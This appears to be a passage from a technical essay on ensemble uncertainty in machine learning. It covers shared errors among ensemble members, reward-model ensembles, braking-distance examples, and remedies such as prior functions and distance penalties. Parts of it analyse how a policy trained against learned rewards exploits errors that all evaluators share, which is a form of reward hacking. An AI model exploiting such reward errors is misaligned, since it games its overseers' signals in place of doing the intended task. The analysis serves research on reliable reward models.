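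Afrin and Shihab estimated how much independent information such panels contain. Averaging four evaluators reduced error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would have, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the evaluators' errors. They measured these errors against another learned evaluator, whose own noise may have inflated the correlation.

Theory supports averaging reward models under some conditions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on the original model's outputs. By the decomposition above, adding members brings the average close enough to the true reward only if the error the members share is small.

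### What optimisation does to shared errors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a shared error that is harmless on average can be serious once training starts to exploit it. The spread penalty discourages exploiting errors made by individual members, but not errors that all members share.

Suppose the car earns more reward for driving faster but has to stop before an obstacle 30 metres away. The ensemble's average prediction allows 65 km/h. If the agent adds the ensemble's spread, multiplied by a weight of 4, to the predicted braking distance, it slows down to 62 km/h, but stopping from that speed takes 38 metres. The highest safe speed is 55 km/h, and the agent would need a weight of about 15 to choose it. For an obstacle 100 metres away, it would need a weight of about 43, so no single weight gives the right speed in both cases.

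The argument that such a policy will go wrong has these premises:

1. The policy can reach situations where all the members predict too high a return, high enough to make them look better than the best real option.
2. The members agree there so closely that the penalty does not cancel the advantage.
3. Training searches thoroughly enough to find these situations.
4. No new data correct the error before the policy is used.

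Together, these premises imply that a policy trained to maximise reward minus spread will lead the agent into situations that all the members overrate. Each premise can fail. The first fails if the data cover everywhere the policy can go, or if the shared error is pessimistic. If the car earned a reward of $x^2$ instead of needing that distance to stop, the same straight line would underestimate the benefit of speed, and the agent would be too cautious.

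The second premise fails when members disagree enough outside the data. The third fails if the search is limited, for example by short rollouts or by a penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. The fourth holds more often in offline learning. It usually fails online, though even an online agent may have one bad accident before it learns.

We can calculate how much the search matters in a simple case. Suppose an agent has $K$ equally good candidates and chooses the one with the highest predicted value, averaged over the ensemble members. The prediction errors are Gaussian and independent between candidates. As before, they have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 between members. The table gives the expected overestimate for the chosen candidate.

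| Candidates | One member | Average of five | Infinitely many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.67 | 2.51 |

An infinite ensemble choosing among 1,000 candidates is as overoptimistic as a single network choosing among 100. The ensemble's spread doesn't help detect this overoptimism, because under these assumptions the spread is independent of the average, so the chosen candidate has the same expected spread as any other.

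Afrin and Shihab prove a general version. If the average's error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any constant offset shared by all candidates. The selected candidate's true quality is, in expectation, below the best candidate's by at most twice that bound. The bound grows slowly with $K$, but adding members does not shrink it to zero, because $v$ includes the variance of the error they share.

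They also compared ways of combining the scores of five evaluators that chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Subtracting a penalty for the spread of the scores and taking the lowest score each selected a correct answer for 13 problems, while the plain average did so for 12. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so this test could hardly have detected a small advantage. But it gives no reason to expect a more cautious rule to remove errors that the evaluators share.

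### How often members do disagree

The argument is weaker where the second premise fails, which happens often. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the spread among ensemble members still ranked errors fairly well at states that policies had exploited, so even there the members' shared errors did not make the spread uninformative.

Disagreement in the ANYmal-D robot model increased with time, but this doesn't fully explain its correlation with the error. When Singh compared predictions at the same depth in different rollouts, all five correlations between disagreement and error were at least 0.58. Disagreement also tracked the error within individual rollouts, so it did more than identify the difficult episodes. These tests covered only ordinary walking, not situations far from the data.

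Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against one reward model also made the others agree less about which answers were best, especially when the models had different pretraining. This disagreement gave some warning of the individual model's errors, which explains why the ensembles helped.

In one family of world models, Vakalis found that disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when actions were random. Disagreement became less informative when either the starting situation or the planned actions were less familiar.

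In a materials science paper, *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of carbon atoms and the forces between them. They built four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each, using bootstrap resamples, different starting weights, randomly disabled units, or copies saved during one training run. They then stretched and compressed simulated crystals beyond the range of the training data.

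Outside that range, the spread increased at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble. For diamond, most of the reference energies lay outside one standard deviation of the predictions.

The cause is not clear. These networks used bounded units, which could make the members more alike at extreme inputs, but Kurniawan and colleagues found the same saturation near normal crystals, where the spread behaved differently. A more modern network design had similar problems. The spread can therefore indicate that a model is outside its training data, but not how far outside, and a low spread may mean that the model is either well inside the data or far outside it.

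### Remedies and the causes they address

Prior functions restore individual variation that training or network size has removed. They can make members disagree even in a region with no data, as in Young's example. But they don't change the error that members share, so the designer has to scale the prior functions so that their spread covers it. A ReLU prior function grows roughly linearly outside the data. If its spread matched the car's braking error at 60 km/h, its spread at 120 km/h would be about a third of the error at that speed.

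Other methods of forcing diversity have similar limits. EDAC makes the members' slopes differ at recorded actions, but this does not guarantee that the members disagree at actions far from those. Separate networks avoid the errors that come from sharing a trunk, as the tests on the ANYmal-D robot showed, but they still share an architecture and data.

To address the effects of size, Kirsch suggests splitting a large network into smaller ones. In some pretrained image classifiers, this can be done by taking the predictions for different parts of the image before the network averages them. For at least some models, disagreement among these predictions identified images to reject better than the original network's own uncertainty did. But the split network's probabilities were less well calibrated, and the best way to split varied. Splitting can recover differences that averaging hides, but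 it can't supply information that every part of the network lacks.

Mixing architectures makes ensemble members less likely to extrapolate in the same direction, provided that the architectures fail differently. At 60 km/h, a ReLU network would predict a braking distance of 27 metres, while the sigmoid network described above would predict between 20 and 23. Combining them increases the spread to between 2 and 3.5 metres. But both predictions are below the true distance of 36 metres, so the average is still wrong by about four or five times the spread. Different pretraining helps for the same reason and has the same limit, as seen with the reward models.

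Building known structure into the members can remove part of the shared error. Rocha and colleagues gave an ensemble the rotational symmetry of $r^{-2}$, and it remained accurate at angles outside the training data. But at unfamiliar distances its error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble. The symmetry was correct, but it does not constrain how the function changes with distance.

Penalising distance from the data addresses missing data and extrapolation because it does not depend on the members disagreeing. Vakalis found that giving equal weight to disagreement and a measure of how well the data supported an input ranked errors better overall than disagreement alone. However, a correction of this kind made the ranking worse in two transfer tests, so the result may not generalise. The penalty also misses errors close to the data, and it depends on how one measures similarity. For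 example, two photographs of a road may have very different pixels even when a driver should respond to both in nearly the same way.

A point far from the training data can still be predictable. Rocha and colleagues trained models on $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ near the origin and tested them further out. Anyone who knows that the function repeats can work out the answer from the training data at 56.3 per cent of the distant test points. A distance-based detector rejected these points along with the rest, which Rocha and colleagues call a false alarm. The rejection was still useful for the ordinary ensemble, whose average error on these points was 4.43.

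Only data from the missing region can correct the shared error whatever its cause. In Young's example one label is enough, or several if the labels are noisy. But an agent that explores where its members disagree will pass over a region where they agree on a wrong prediction. An agent that maximises predicted reward will visit regions its members overrate and can learn from the lower reward it receives there, but it may never visit a region they underrate. For reward models, people can label outputs produced after optimisation, where the lists and overlong summaries appear. An offline agent can't collect such data itself, so someone has to decide which missing situations matter and record them before the agent is deployed.
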